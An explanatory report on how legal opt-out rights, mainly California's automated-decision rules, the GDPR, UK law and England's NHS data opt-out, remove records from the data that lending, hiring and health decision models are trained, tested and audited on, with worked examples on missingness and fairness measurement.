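# How opt-out rights change the data that deployed decision models learn and are evaluated on

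## What a decision model records and what an opt-out takes away

A decision model is software that turns facts about a person into a score, which is used to make or guide a decision about that person, such as whether to grant a loan, a job or release from custody. Some laws let people refuse such a decision, or refuse a later use of their records. Either refusal is an opt-out if the organisation includes people until they object. Someone who opts out of the automated decision takes the human route, in which an employee decides the case.

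An organisation still has to make decisions about people who opt out. A bank, for example, must still lend or decline, whoever makes the judgement. The target population is everyone the organisation decides about, whether or not the model scores them, and it consists of people who stay and people who leave. The organisation's knowledge of its model comes from stored records, which are incomplete or gone for people who leave. It therefore relies mainly on data from people who stay to train the next version of the model, measure its error rates and check for discrimination.

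Lending is a convenient example because repayment is an easy outcome to define and the process is already heavily automated. Upstart (2026), a US company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that over 90% of its loans go through without anyone at Upstart intervening.

### The path of one application

Suppose someone applies online for an $8,000 loan to be repaid over three years. The applicant enters their income, employment, rent and debts, and the lender adds a credit report. These inputs are the model's features. The *Comment for 1002.12* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, allows a US lender that decides mechanically to keep only the items it entered into the system, without the full written application. An applicant's explanation of a gap in employment may therefore never reach the data.

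Race and sex are often missing from the record too. According to the manual of the FDIC, a US bank regulator, US lenders may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless a rule requires the question or an exception applies. One exception covers a lender testing its own compliance. Where the rules require the information for monitoring, the lender must record and keep it.

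The model then turns the features into a score, an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender compares the score with a cut-off and approves or rejects the application. A careful lender stores the score, the model version, the cut-off and the decision, because a later model may score the same person differently. In most cases, the CFPB rule requires a US lender to keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. If the applicant withdraws, the 25 months run from the date of the application, and the lender must keep everything it holds about the applicant, including any note of the action taken. A three-year loan lasts longer than that, so a lender that wants to connect the original features with the final outcome has to keep the features longer than the rule requires.

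Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation sees only for people who received a certain decision. For example, a lender eventually records whether the applicants it approved repaid or defaulted, but it does not find out whether those it rejected would have repaid.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail to illustrate the difficulty, since a court can see whether defendants return only if a judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes how this complicates evaluation, because the data come from the same decision system that people want to improve. Lenders can fill some of the gap with outside data. Upstart reported in its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 that it had matched past applicants to similar loans they took elsewhere, which added many people who had never borrowed through Upstart to its training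 data. The gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large on loans that Upstart had not previously won. Matching cannot help with applicants who did not borrow from any lender.

Once enough outcomes are known, the lender sets some finished records aside as a test set and compares the model's predictions with what happened. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that a test set of accepted clients contains the applicants whom the earlier model scored as least risky, so a lender that tests on it will overestimate the model's performance on all applicants.

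One error matters especially to applicants. The false-rejection rate is the share of people who would have repaid whom the model rejects. For a group g:

false-rejection rate of g = (people in g who would repay and whom the model rejects) ÷ (people in g who would repay)

This is one minus the true-positive rate, which is the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves. It is hard to measure because the denominator includes people whose repayment nobody observed.

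A fairness audit compares a model's decisions or error rates across groups such as sexes or races. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses two common measures. Demographic parity is the largest difference between any two groups' approval rates. Equalized odds is the larger of two differences, the largest between any two groups' true-positive rates and the largest between any two groups' false-positive rates (the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves). Two groups' false-rejection rates differ by the same amount as their true-positive rates.

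Retraining means fitting the model again on records accumulated since its deployment. It completes a loop that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes, in which past decisions and outcomes go into a database, developers build new models from it, and those models inform the next decisions. A person absent from the database contributes no data to the retraining.

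### What can be missing, and which calculation suffers

An opt-out may remove some or all of a person's record. Which parts are missing depends on the right and on how the organisation carries it out. Parts also go missing for reasons unrelated to opt-outs.

| What is missing | How it can happen | What the lender can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The applicant forbids reuse, and the lender keeps the decision but strips the inputs | Retrain on this person, score them later, or see how they differ from others |
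| Score | The applicant takes the human route, so the model never runs | Count the model's approvals and errors for this person |
| Outcome | The lender rejects the applicant, or may not link repayment to the application | Check a prediction, or learn how features relate to repayment |
| Group membership | The lender never asks, or the applicant declines to answer | Place this person in a fairness audit |
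| The whole record | The lender deletes the file or leaves it out of the data for analysis | Any of these things, or even count the person as an applicant |

A missing score is the easiest of these to restore. If the lender still has the applicant's features and the law allows it, it can run the model on them without acting on the result, which is called shadow scoring. Human review can also add an outcome, because an employee may approve someone the model would have rejected, and the lender then sees whether that person repays.

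Losing the whole record is much worse than losing the outcome. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) studies loan data in which past rejections had removed entire rows. An auditor wants to know a model's error rate among everyone in a group who has the same true outcome, but can compute it only for those whose rows survive. The two rates match if, among people in the same group with the same outcome, whether a row survives is independent of the model's decision. In lending it is not, because past approvals and the new model's decisions both depend on the applicants' features. The paper proves that error rates computed from the surviving rows then stay wrong however many records the lender collects. Approval rates by group are wrong for the same reason.

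If a machine made every past decision from features that the lender stored, and group membership has no separate effect on repayment, the remaining rows still give the correct relation between features and repayment. The lender needs outside data to learn the mix of features among all applicants, because no statistical method can recover it from those rows alone. If a human made the decisions using an unrecorded factor that directly affects repayment, the relation between features and repayment can't be recovered from the rows either. Goel and colleagues had loan officers and judges in mind, but an opt-out resembles this human case more than the automated one, because the applicant makes the choice for reasons that the lender seldom records.

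Missing group labels don't change a model's overall error rate, but they make the audit less informative. Without them, as Tomar notes, an auditor cannot tell who benefited, who was harmed, or whether a disparity changed after an attempt to fix it. How much this matters depends on the auditor's task. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels in US census survey data and checked which of several fairness fixes an audit would recommend. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and only reran the audit with a different random seed and sample of rows. This is reassuring about choosing a fix, but it doesn't show that an auditor can measure a gap without labels, because Tomar used the full labels to measure the gaps.

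### Missing for what reason

How much missing records distort a rate depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, in a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random", and that later authors used "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Most later authors meant a stronger condition that covers every pattern that could have occurred, which is the relevant one for a lender that recomputes a rate on new data every quarter.

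Kozodoi and colleagues state the definitions in terms of lending. Here, X stands for the stored features, Y for repayment, and R for whether the lender has the outcome on file.

Outcomes are missing completely at random if everyone's outcome has the same chance of being missing, so that P(R | X, Y) = P(R). A lender that approved applications by lottery would leave gaps like this, but hardly any lender does. The case still matters because most simple fixes for missing data are valid only when outcomes are missing completely at random, as van Buuren warns in the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. The simplest fix is to compute everything on only the people whose outcomes were recorded.

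Outcomes are missing at random if the chance that one is missing depends only on things the lender still observes: P(R | X, Y) = P(R | X). The name is misleading, because the process may involve no chance at all. For example, if a lender always follows the same scorecard and stores every input to it, low scorers have no outcomes on file, but the stored features fully determine which applicants those are.

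Outcomes are missing not at random if the chance of a missing outcome also depends on something unobserved that is tied to the outcome. P(R | X, Y) then differs from P(R | X). In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, staff reject an applicant with a good score because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt. The model has no feature for these judgments, so two applicants can look identical in the data even though the riskier one was rejected and has no recorded outcome. The same can happen when a new privacy rule removes a feature that an earlier model used, because the feature affected who got a loan and the lender can no longer adjust for it.

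Opt-outs can fall into any of these categories. If younger applicants opt out more often, and age is the whole explanation, the gaps are missing at random for a lender that still holds everyone's age. If people opt out because they expect to lose their job, and nothing in the file reflects that expectation, the gaps are missing not at random. The lender can rarely tell from its stored data which case applies, because nobody recorded the fact that would settle it.

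The category of missingness therefore depends partly on what data the lender keeps, not only on why applicants opt out. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, define missingness relative to a chosen set of variables. Suppose again that age drives opt-outs and is also associated with repayment. A lender that deletes the ages of people who opt out probably can't correct a problem that it could have corrected had it kept them. Storing and using every available variable doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because Mathur and colleagues show that adding a fully observed variable to the analysis can create a dependence between the missing value and the missingness that was absent before. This can happen, for instance, when one hidden cause links that variable to the missing value and another links it to the missingness. In their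 study of a Stockholm health survey, income appeared to be such a variable, and including it shrank the estimated effects.

### An invented lender

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 applications in a year, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. In group A, 80% of applicants would repay a loan, compared with 70% in group B. Applicants may opt out of the model's decision, and members of group B do so three times as often as members of group A.

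| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 6,400 | 1,400 | 7,800 |
| Opt out | 400 (5%) | 300 (15%) | 700 |
| Opt out and would repay | 320 | 210 | 530 |
| Stay | 7,600 | 1,700 | 9,300 |
| Stay and would repay | 6,080 | 1,190 | 7,270 |

Within each group, the people who leave would repay exactly as often as the people who stay. This assumption deliberately removes the most obvious difference between them. A less obvious difference is still possible, because the model could have rejected a larger or smaller share of the 530 people who left and would have repaid. The model can score one person far lower than another who is equally likely to repay, perhaps because the first person's income arrives irregularly.

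The example also assumes that the lender knows whether each person who stays would repay, including the people it rejects. Real lenders don't know this because of selective labels: they observe repayment only for the people they lend to. The assumption separates the effect of opt-outs from this problem, which lenders would have even if nobody opted out.

### What decides the size of the error

Take the people in one group who would repay, and let w be the share of them who leave. The group's true false-rejection rate is an average of the rate among those who stay, with weight 1 − w, and the rate among those who leave, with weight w. A lender that measures only the people who stay is therefore off by

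w × (rate among those who stay − rate among those who leave)

For the invented lender, w is 5% for group A and 15% for group B. The lender can usually count how many people leave if it keeps a tally. The difference in rates between the groups is harder to measure, and there is little reason to assume it is zero. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) observe in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that researchers often test methods for removing people's data from trained models by deleting records uniformly at random, whereas real requests will depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles, and on the data themselves.

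Anyone who runs or audits a decision model therefore needs to know how well the records of the people who stay represent everyone the organisation makes decisions about. That depends on how many people opt out and how much they differ from those who stay.

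## Which opt-out rights exist and which records each removes

The right people use partly determines how well the remaining records represent everyone. Someone can refuse a model's decision before the model runs, or appeal to a human afterwards. They can also refuse the reuse of their record for training or research, ask the organisation to erase it, or decline to state their race or sex. The table shows what an organisation has left in each case if it removes only what it must.

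| What the person does | Features | Score | Outcome | Group label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the automated decision beforehand | Kept, because the human route needs them | Never created | Exists if an employee approves the person | Unchanged |
| Appeals to a human afterwards | Kept, often with new information from the appeal | Kept | Exists for everyone finally approved, including some whom the model rejected | Unchanged |
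| Refuses reuse for training or research | Kept for the original purpose only | Kept for the original purpose only | Kept for the original purpose only | Kept for the original purpose only |
| Has the data erased | Gone, unless another law requires the organisation to keep them | Usually gone | Usually gone | Usually gone |
| Declines to state group membership | Kept | Kept | Unchanged | Missing |

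The details vary by law. In California, a deletion request covers information that a business collected from the person. Under that wording, an employer could delete an applicant's form and still keep a reference from a former manager. Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, which includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. The business may then still have the group label on file, but an auditor can use it only if the law still permits audits.

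### California's opt-out from automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give people a right to opt out of automated decisions. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the opt-out requirement. As of early December 2026, many Californians cannot yet use the right, and there is no experience yet to show who will use it.

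The regulations apply to "automated decisionmaking technology", or ADMT. This is technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, or to substantially replace it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output,
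- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employee who approves whatever the software recommends does not meet this test. If an employee does meet it, the software is not ADMT, and these regulations give the person affected by the decision no right to opt out of it.

The California Privacy Protection Agency originally planned a much wider right. Its *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer relied on heavily. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 to focus on the riskier uses, those without any human involvement, and to make compliance simpler, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.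 It estimates that 5,233 firms, 10% of businesses, will have to follow the ADMT rules, based on its own knowledge of how businesses use such technology.

Critics of the narrower definition thought companies would add a token reviewer to escape the rules. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, several commenters pointed out that people tend to over-rely on automated systems, and some asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. Other commenters welcomed the narrower definition because it focused the rules on systems that run without human oversight.

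The definition affects data as well as privacy. A company can score every applicant by adding a qualified reviewer, because nobody can then opt out. But the reviewer's judgement will affect whose outcomes the company sees. If reviewers reject people because of unrecorded facts, outcomes are missing not at random, as with the British court judgments described earlier.

### Which decisions count

The right applies to "significant decisions", meaning decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Work includes hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and contracting. Advertising doesn't count, and neither does refusing someone a home solely because it is occupied or because they haven't paid.

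The 2024 draft also listed criminal justice, insurance, and essential goods and services. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed all of these to simplify implementation, but left open the possibility of revisiting the definition. Removing criminal justice makes little difference to bail, because the regulations bind businesses, not courts. Removing insurance also has a limited effect, because information that an insurer uses to service a policy falls under California's Insurance Code rather than the privacy act.

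Lending is still on the list, but the parent statute exempts most of the data that consumer lenders use. Section 1798.145 of the California Civil Code excludes personal information that a company collects or processes subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main US financial privacy law. That act covers information that applicants and borrowers provide to obtain a financial product for personal, family or household purposes. Section 1798.145 also excludes activities that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, such as a lender's use of a credit report. Someone applying for an $8,000 personal loan therefore probably has no right under these regulations to opt out of the lender's model.

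The exemption applies to data rather than to whole institutions, so a bank that screens job applicants with software must still follow the regulations for those applicants. The regulations may also cover some business loans, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act concerns personal and household finance. Still, the invented lender in the previous section illustrates the arithmetic of opt-outs and is not a forecast for most California consumer lenders in 2027.

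### What happens when someone opts out

Before a business collects information that it plans to process with ADMT, it must give the person a notice explaining the purpose of the technology, how to opt out, and how the business will decide about people who do. Consumer Reports (2025), a US consumer organisation, had asked for that last item and welcomed its inclusion. Applicants who learn that a human decision takes three weeks may choose differently from those who expect one the same day, so changing the notice or the human process could change who opts out, and therefore the data.

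The regulations require a business to offer at least two ways to opt out. It may not require an account, proof of identity or any information beyond what it needs to carry out the request, so it cannot make people explain their reasons. A voluntary question seems compatible with the rule, but the people who answer it may not be typical of those who opt out. The business therefore has no guaranteed way to learn people's reasons, which would best show whether its data are missing at random.

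If a person opts out before the business starts processing, the business must not process their information with that ADMT, so no score will exist. If the person opts out later, the business has 15 business days to stop. It must also wait at least 12 months before asking the person to consent to the technology again. For an employer that scores the same staff every quarter, one refusal can therefore leave that person's scores missing from at least four rounds of data.

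### Why an appeal keeps a person in the scored data

A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the model's output and consider whatever the person submits to support the appeal, and the appeal must be easy to make. The business decides whether to rely on this exception, so a person may be able to appeal but not opt out.

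The two arrangements sound similar, since in both a human can end up deciding the case. They differ in when the person leaves the model's process:

1. With an opt-out, the person refuses, the model never runs, and an employee decides. The organisation has a human decision and no score to compare it with.
2. With an appeal, the model runs and the organisation stores the score and the decision. The person then objects, and a reviewer upholds or reverses the decision. The organisation has both decisions.

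With 700 opt-outs, the invented lender has scores for 9,300 of its 10,000 applicants. If it offered an appeal instead of an opt-out, it would have scores for all 10,000 and could calculate the model's approval rate for everyone, and for each group if it has group labels.

Appeals can also reveal a model's errors. Suppose 100 rejected applicants appeal, a reviewer approves 40 of them, and 32 of the 40 repay. The lender has found 32 people whom its model wrongly rejected. Because of selective labels, it normally wouldn't have learned about any of them. The lender can't conclude that 80% of rejected applicants would repay, because these 40 chose to appeal and then persuaded a reviewer. Someone with a good explanation for a missed payment is more likely to do both.

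That explanation should be recorded in the data. If the lender stores what the applicant submitted and why the reviewer changed the decision, an analyst can at least partly explain how these outcomes arose. Storing only the reversal makes the reviewer's reasons another unrecorded factor. Linking the appeal to the original file should be straightforward, because a business must verify the identity of someone who appeals, though it is not allowed to require verification for an opt-out.

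An appeal is clearly better than an opt-out for measurement, but it gives the individual less. A person who objects to a machine judging them at all cannot prevent it with an appeal, and the reviewer sees the model's output before deciding. An opt-out allows a decision that the model did not influence.

### The exception for hiring

Employers and schools also need not offer an opt-out from hiring or admission decisions if they use the ADMT solely to assess a person's ability to perform at work or in an educational programme, and if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception applies to assigning work and setting pay. No such exception covers promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, so employers must offer either the opt-out or an appeal for those decisions.

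For hiring, the draft would have required the employer to evaluate the technology first and to adopt safeguards for accuracy and non-discrimination. The final rule requires only that the technology works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The California Privacy Protection Agency called this a flexible standard that would be simpler to follow.

An employer that relies on the exception would still be unwise to skip the evaluation, because it has to be right about both conditions. It is well placed to run one, since nobody has opted out and every applicant has a score. Selective labels and missing group labels still limit what it can measure, as they would without a right to opt out.

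### The dispute over refusing to train the model

Opting out of a decision does not necessarily keep a person's record out of the next version of the model. The 2024 draft included a separate right to refuse the use of personal information for training, which businesses would have had to offer "in all circumstances". The agency dropped this right in the May 2025 revision.

Business groups had objected to the draft's reach. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the California Privacy Protection Agency was creating opt-out rights that were not in the statute, and that the right to opt out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. In comments the agency published, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for excluding fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) from the definition of training. It thought the rules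 should cover uses that consumers encounter but not companies' internal operations.

The legal disagreement is over whether training automated decisionmaking technology counts as using it. The statute directs the agency to write opt-out rules "with respect to a business' use of automated decisionmaking technology". Training can be seen as preparation for use, which supports the business groups, or as a use in itself, which supports the draft. The agency never had to settle the question, because it removed the training right to simplify the rules. It said it might revisit the scope of these rules.

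The argument for a right to opt out of training is that opting out of only the decision gives people limited control. An applicant who distrusts a hiring model can have an employee assess them instead, but the employer may still use their application and later performance to improve the model. Opting out before training is also more reliable than requesting erasure afterward, because deleting a record does not by itself undo what a trained model has learned from it.

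One statistical argument against a training right is that it harms people who never used it. If certain kinds of applicant withdraw their records, the model learns less about similar applicants who stay. The size of this harm depends on who leaves. If everyone who opted out at the invented lender also withdrew from training, group B's share of the records would fall only from 20% to about 18%. The harm could be greater if the people leaving group B were unusual. For example, if most of its self-employed applicants withdrew, the model would have few examples from which to learn how self-employed people in group B repay.

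This argument also applies to testing, arguably more strongly. A company may train an adequate model without data from people who opted out, but it cannot check how the model performs on them without some of their data. A law could let people refuse training while allowing a narrow, protected use of their records to check for errors and discrimination. This would preserve much of the evidence an auditor needs, but people would not fully control their records.

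California still requires a business to carry out a risk assessment before using personal information to train automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions. The assessment must cover the purpose, the categories of data, how long the business will keep them and the possible harms, including unlawful discrimination. It must also give the approximate number of people whose data the business plans to process. An auditor can compare that number with a count of all applicants to get a first indication of how many are missing from the data.

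Reuse must also be compatible with what people could reasonably expect when the business collected their data. For example, the California Privacy Protection Agency considers the link to customers' expectations weak when a cloud storage company uses their information to develop unrelated facial recognition. Using job applications to improve the same employer's hiring model is closer to what applicants could expect, but the regulations don't explicitly allow it in every case.

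### Is shadow scoring legal?

Shadow scoring means running the model without acting on the result. It would restore the scores that an opt-out removes. The approved text of section 7221, which contains the opt-out, does not mention shadow scoring and can be read in two ways.

On the permissive reading, the right covers only "the use of ADMT to make a significant decision". A shadow score isn't used to make a decision, so producing one after a person opts out still honors their request. The definition of ADMT gives this reading some support, because it concerns technology that replaces human decision-making, which a model running in the background does not do.

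On the strict reading, the business may not run the model at all on the personal information of someone who has opted out. When someone opts out in advance, the business "must not initiate processing of the consumer's personal information using that ADMT". When someone opts out later, it must stop such processing. Neither duty has an exception for testing. The regulations also define a request to opt out as a request that the business not use ADMT "with respect to the consumer", which is broader than a request not to be judged by it. A California Privacy Protection Agency fact sheet on an earlier draft was similarly broad and listed collection, use, disclosure and retention among the things a business would no longer do with the person's information using that ADMT.

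It is therefore unclear whether shadow scoring is legal, though the strict reading fits the operative wording better. A business that shadow-scores people who opted out, without their permission, is taking a legal risk. This is a problem for auditors, who need those scores to measure the model's errors among people who opt out.

It is also unclear whether a business may keep scores that already exist when someone opts out. The 2024 draft stated that a business must "neither use nor retain" personal information that the ADMT had previously processed. The final text omits that sentence, but the California Privacy Protection Agency explained that it was unnecessary because a business that ceases processing already cannot use or retain the information. Taken literally, this would also apply to the model's input features, even though the employee on the human route needs many of them and other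 laws may require the business to keep them. A more workable interpretation is that the business must stop holding or using the information through the ADMT. The regulations do not spell this out, so an auditor should not assume that the scores of people who opted out late will still be available.

A business has safer options, such as asking people who opt out for permission to run the model only for testing. It may let them choose specific uses to allow, provided it also offers a single option to refuse all uses. The people who agree will not represent everyone who opts out, but their scores would still provide some information. The business could also count opt-outs and record the outcomes of the human decision process without running the model.

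### Other US states, the EU and the United Kingdom

Colorado's Privacy Act of 2021 created a right to opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A later Colorado bill, SB 26-189, also concerns automated decisions. Colorado's definitions may differ from California's, so an organisation that operates in both states should check its Colorado duties separately.

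Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to object. The court also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to someone else.

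Article 22 makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The effect on data depends on which exception the organisation uses. With the contract exception, the model scores everyone and some people then ask for a human, so the records resemble those from a Californian appeal. With the consent exception, the model scores only people who opt in. This may leave a much larger gap in the records than an opt-out, because it excludes people who do nothing as well as those who object.

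In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. That would make the contract exception easier to rely on, so more organisations would score everyone and handle objections afterwards.

The United Kingdom has already moved in this direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Organisations may generally make such decisions if they tell people about them, let people make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to significant decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such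 as health or ethnicity. A British lender that uses only ordinary financial data can therefore score every applicant and should have few missing scores.

The GDPR has a right similar to the training opt-out that California dropped. If an organisation trains a model on the basis of its "legitimate interests", a person can object under Article 21, and the organisation must stop using that person's data unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, with an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. Two European lenders with identical models could have different training data because one relies on legitimate interests and the other on a different legal basis.

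### Refusing the reuse of health records

Health systems instead let patients opt out of secondary use, meaning any use of their records beyond their own treatment. The patient still receives care and the hospital keeps the complete record, but researchers and developers may not receive it.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will let people opt out of secondary use of their health data at any time without giving a reason, and change their minds later. Permitted secondary uses include training, testing and evaluating algorithms. Most of the rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029, so this opt-out does not affect any data yet. National law may allow certain public-interest uses of the records of people who have opted out.

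An opt-out does not affect permits that the authorities issued before it. Suppose a developer obtains training data under a permit issued in 2030 and test data under one issued in 2032. Someone who opts out in 2031 may be in the training data but not in the test data. If many people opt out between the two permits, a difference in measured accuracy between the two sets could come from the change in patients rather than from the model.

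The National Health Service (NHS) introduced England's national data opt-out in 2018. It covers confidential patient information that organisations use for research and planning. It generally does not cover properly anonymised data, studies to which the patient has consented, or disclosures that the law requires. A study that uses identifiable records without individual consent therefore loses everyone who opted out, while a study of the same hospital's patients that uses anonymised records may lose nobody. Before comparing the two datasets, an auditor needs to know the legal basis for each release.

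These health opt-outs have almost the opposite effect to California's. A Californian who opts out of a hiring model avoids its decision, but their record may still help train it. An English patient who uses the national opt-out may be absent from the data that developers use to build and test a model, but their hospital can still use that model in their care.

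## Who opts out and how they differ from those who stay

Many Californians cannot yet opt out of an automated decision, so most of the evidence about people who opt out comes from other kinds of refusal. Patients have refused research on their health records, internet users have refused tracking, and job applicants have turned down interviews conducted by software.

A study can compare the traits (such as age or income) or the outcomes (such as repayment) of people who opt out and people who stay. To show that data are missing not at random, it must compare the outcomes of people in the two groups who have the same traits.

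Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files and 100 of them opt out. Of those 100, 60 would repay (60%), compared with 720 of the 900 who stay (80%). This means that 7.7% of the applicants who would repay opt out (60 of 780), compared with 18.2% of those who would default (40 of 220). The chance of opting out depends on the outcome even though the features are the same, so these data are missing not at random.

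Differences in traits between people who opt out and those who stay affect how often the model rejects people. A lender that keeps the features of people who leave can try to adjust for the differences.

### English patients who refuse research on their records

The largest counts come from England's national data opt-out. In May 2021 the UK government launched a plan to pool the records of general practitioners (GPs) in a central database, and campaigners urged patients to opt out before a June deadline. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports, from published totals, that 1.34 million people opted out in one month and that the rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients.

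| Group | End of May 2021 | End of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| Aged 30–39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Aged 40–49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Aged 70–79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| Aged 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |
| Female | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Male | 2.51% | 4.41% |

In May the opt-out rate was highest among people in their seventies, but in June it was highest among those in their thirties. A developer relying on the May figures in July would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order. News and campaigns can change who opts out as well as how many do, so an organisation has to keep measuring both.

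Opt-out rates varied more by place than by age or sex. By the end of June they ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship with deprivation, although they knew only how deprived the area around each GP practice was, not each patient's circumstances. They also had separate totals for each trait, so they could not tell, for example, whether young women in cities were especially likely to opt out. The totals contain nothing about patients' health, so they can show only how those who opted out differed in the recorded traits.

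*The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) examined the system that preceded the national opt-out. Among hospital outpatients, the opt-out rate was 4.61% for Black patients, 2.87% for white patients and 1.91% for Asian patients. Opt-outs were less common in the most deprived areas, a pattern that was not clear in 2021.

Piel and colleagues also found that some opt-outs may not have been the patients' own choice. Of 6,854 practices with a known opt-out rate in December 2017, 188 had rates above 10% and 24 had rates above 50%. A few practices with thousands of patients had rates above 90%, which individual decisions can hardly explain. Tazare and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that a small number of practices opted patients out by default. Where that happened, the gap between patients who were opted out and those who stayed depended on where they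 were registered, not on their health or reasons. A lender could create a similar gap if one branch routinely steered its customers to the human route.

The national opt-out rate has changed little since the 2021 campaign, from 5.39% in November 2021 to 5.62% on 31 May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026). It also reports a survey of 1,279 UK adults, in which 27% thought they had opted out. If respondents had opted out at the national rate, roughly four in five of those people were mistaken. People who reported opting out were more confident than average that the NHS keeps data safe (64% against 52%), but this describes people who believe they have opted out, not necessarily those who have. Women were less likely than men to report an opt-out, although official counts show they are more likely to have opted out. An organisation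 should therefore count opt-outs from its own records rather than by asking people.

### What the missing patients could hide

Lewis and Hardelid (2020), in *National data opt out programme*, calculated how wrong published maternity statistics could be. They took three areas with different opt-out rates and assumed that women giving birth opted out as often as everyone else in their area. They then supposed that none of the missing women had the outcome in question, and afterwards that all of them did. If r is the published rate and w is the share of people missing, the true rate must lie between:

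(1 − w) × r and (1 − w) × r + w

The distance between the two limits is always w, the share who opted out, however common the outcome is. In Oldham, where about 10% had opted out, the published caesarean rate was 28.3%, but the true rate could have been anything from 25.5% to 35.6%. The published share of babies with very low birth weight was 1.22%, and the true share could have been between 1.1% and 11.2%. The same amount of missing data therefore matters much more for a rare outcome. In Bradford City, where only 0.3% had opted out, the missing records could hardly have changed the caesarean rate.

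The calculation shows that, for rare outcomes, the opt-out rate alone rules out little. That rate cannot exclude even the unlikely case that every missing baby had a very low birth weight. The calculation contains no measured outcomes for women who opted out, so it is not evidence that they differed from those who stayed.

Opt-outs can also distort the relationships that a model learns. Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, of whom 10% had anxiety and 1% had a rare cancer, with no connection between the two. If only one of the conditions affected the chance of opting out, the remaining data still showed no connection. If both did, the data could show a false connection. Losing records by itself did less damage. In another example, a study's chance of detecting a real rise in a rare cancer fell from 80% to 78% when 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% when 20% did.

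### Refusing and not answering

Opt-in studies don't reliably show who opts out, because they count everyone who does nothing as refusing. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records, only two of which included an opt-out.

One of those two was an Australian experiment that randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to an opt-in or an opt-out for linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. The opt-in kept 21.3% of the children in the data and the opt-out kept 95.6%. Mothers who opted in were older, better educated and better paid than those who didn't. In the opt-out group, the researchers found no significant difference in age, education or income between mothers who opted out and those who stayed. But only 25 mothers opted out, so the comparison could have missed a large difference.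 In the other study, of American hospital patients, those who refused were older but no less healthy.

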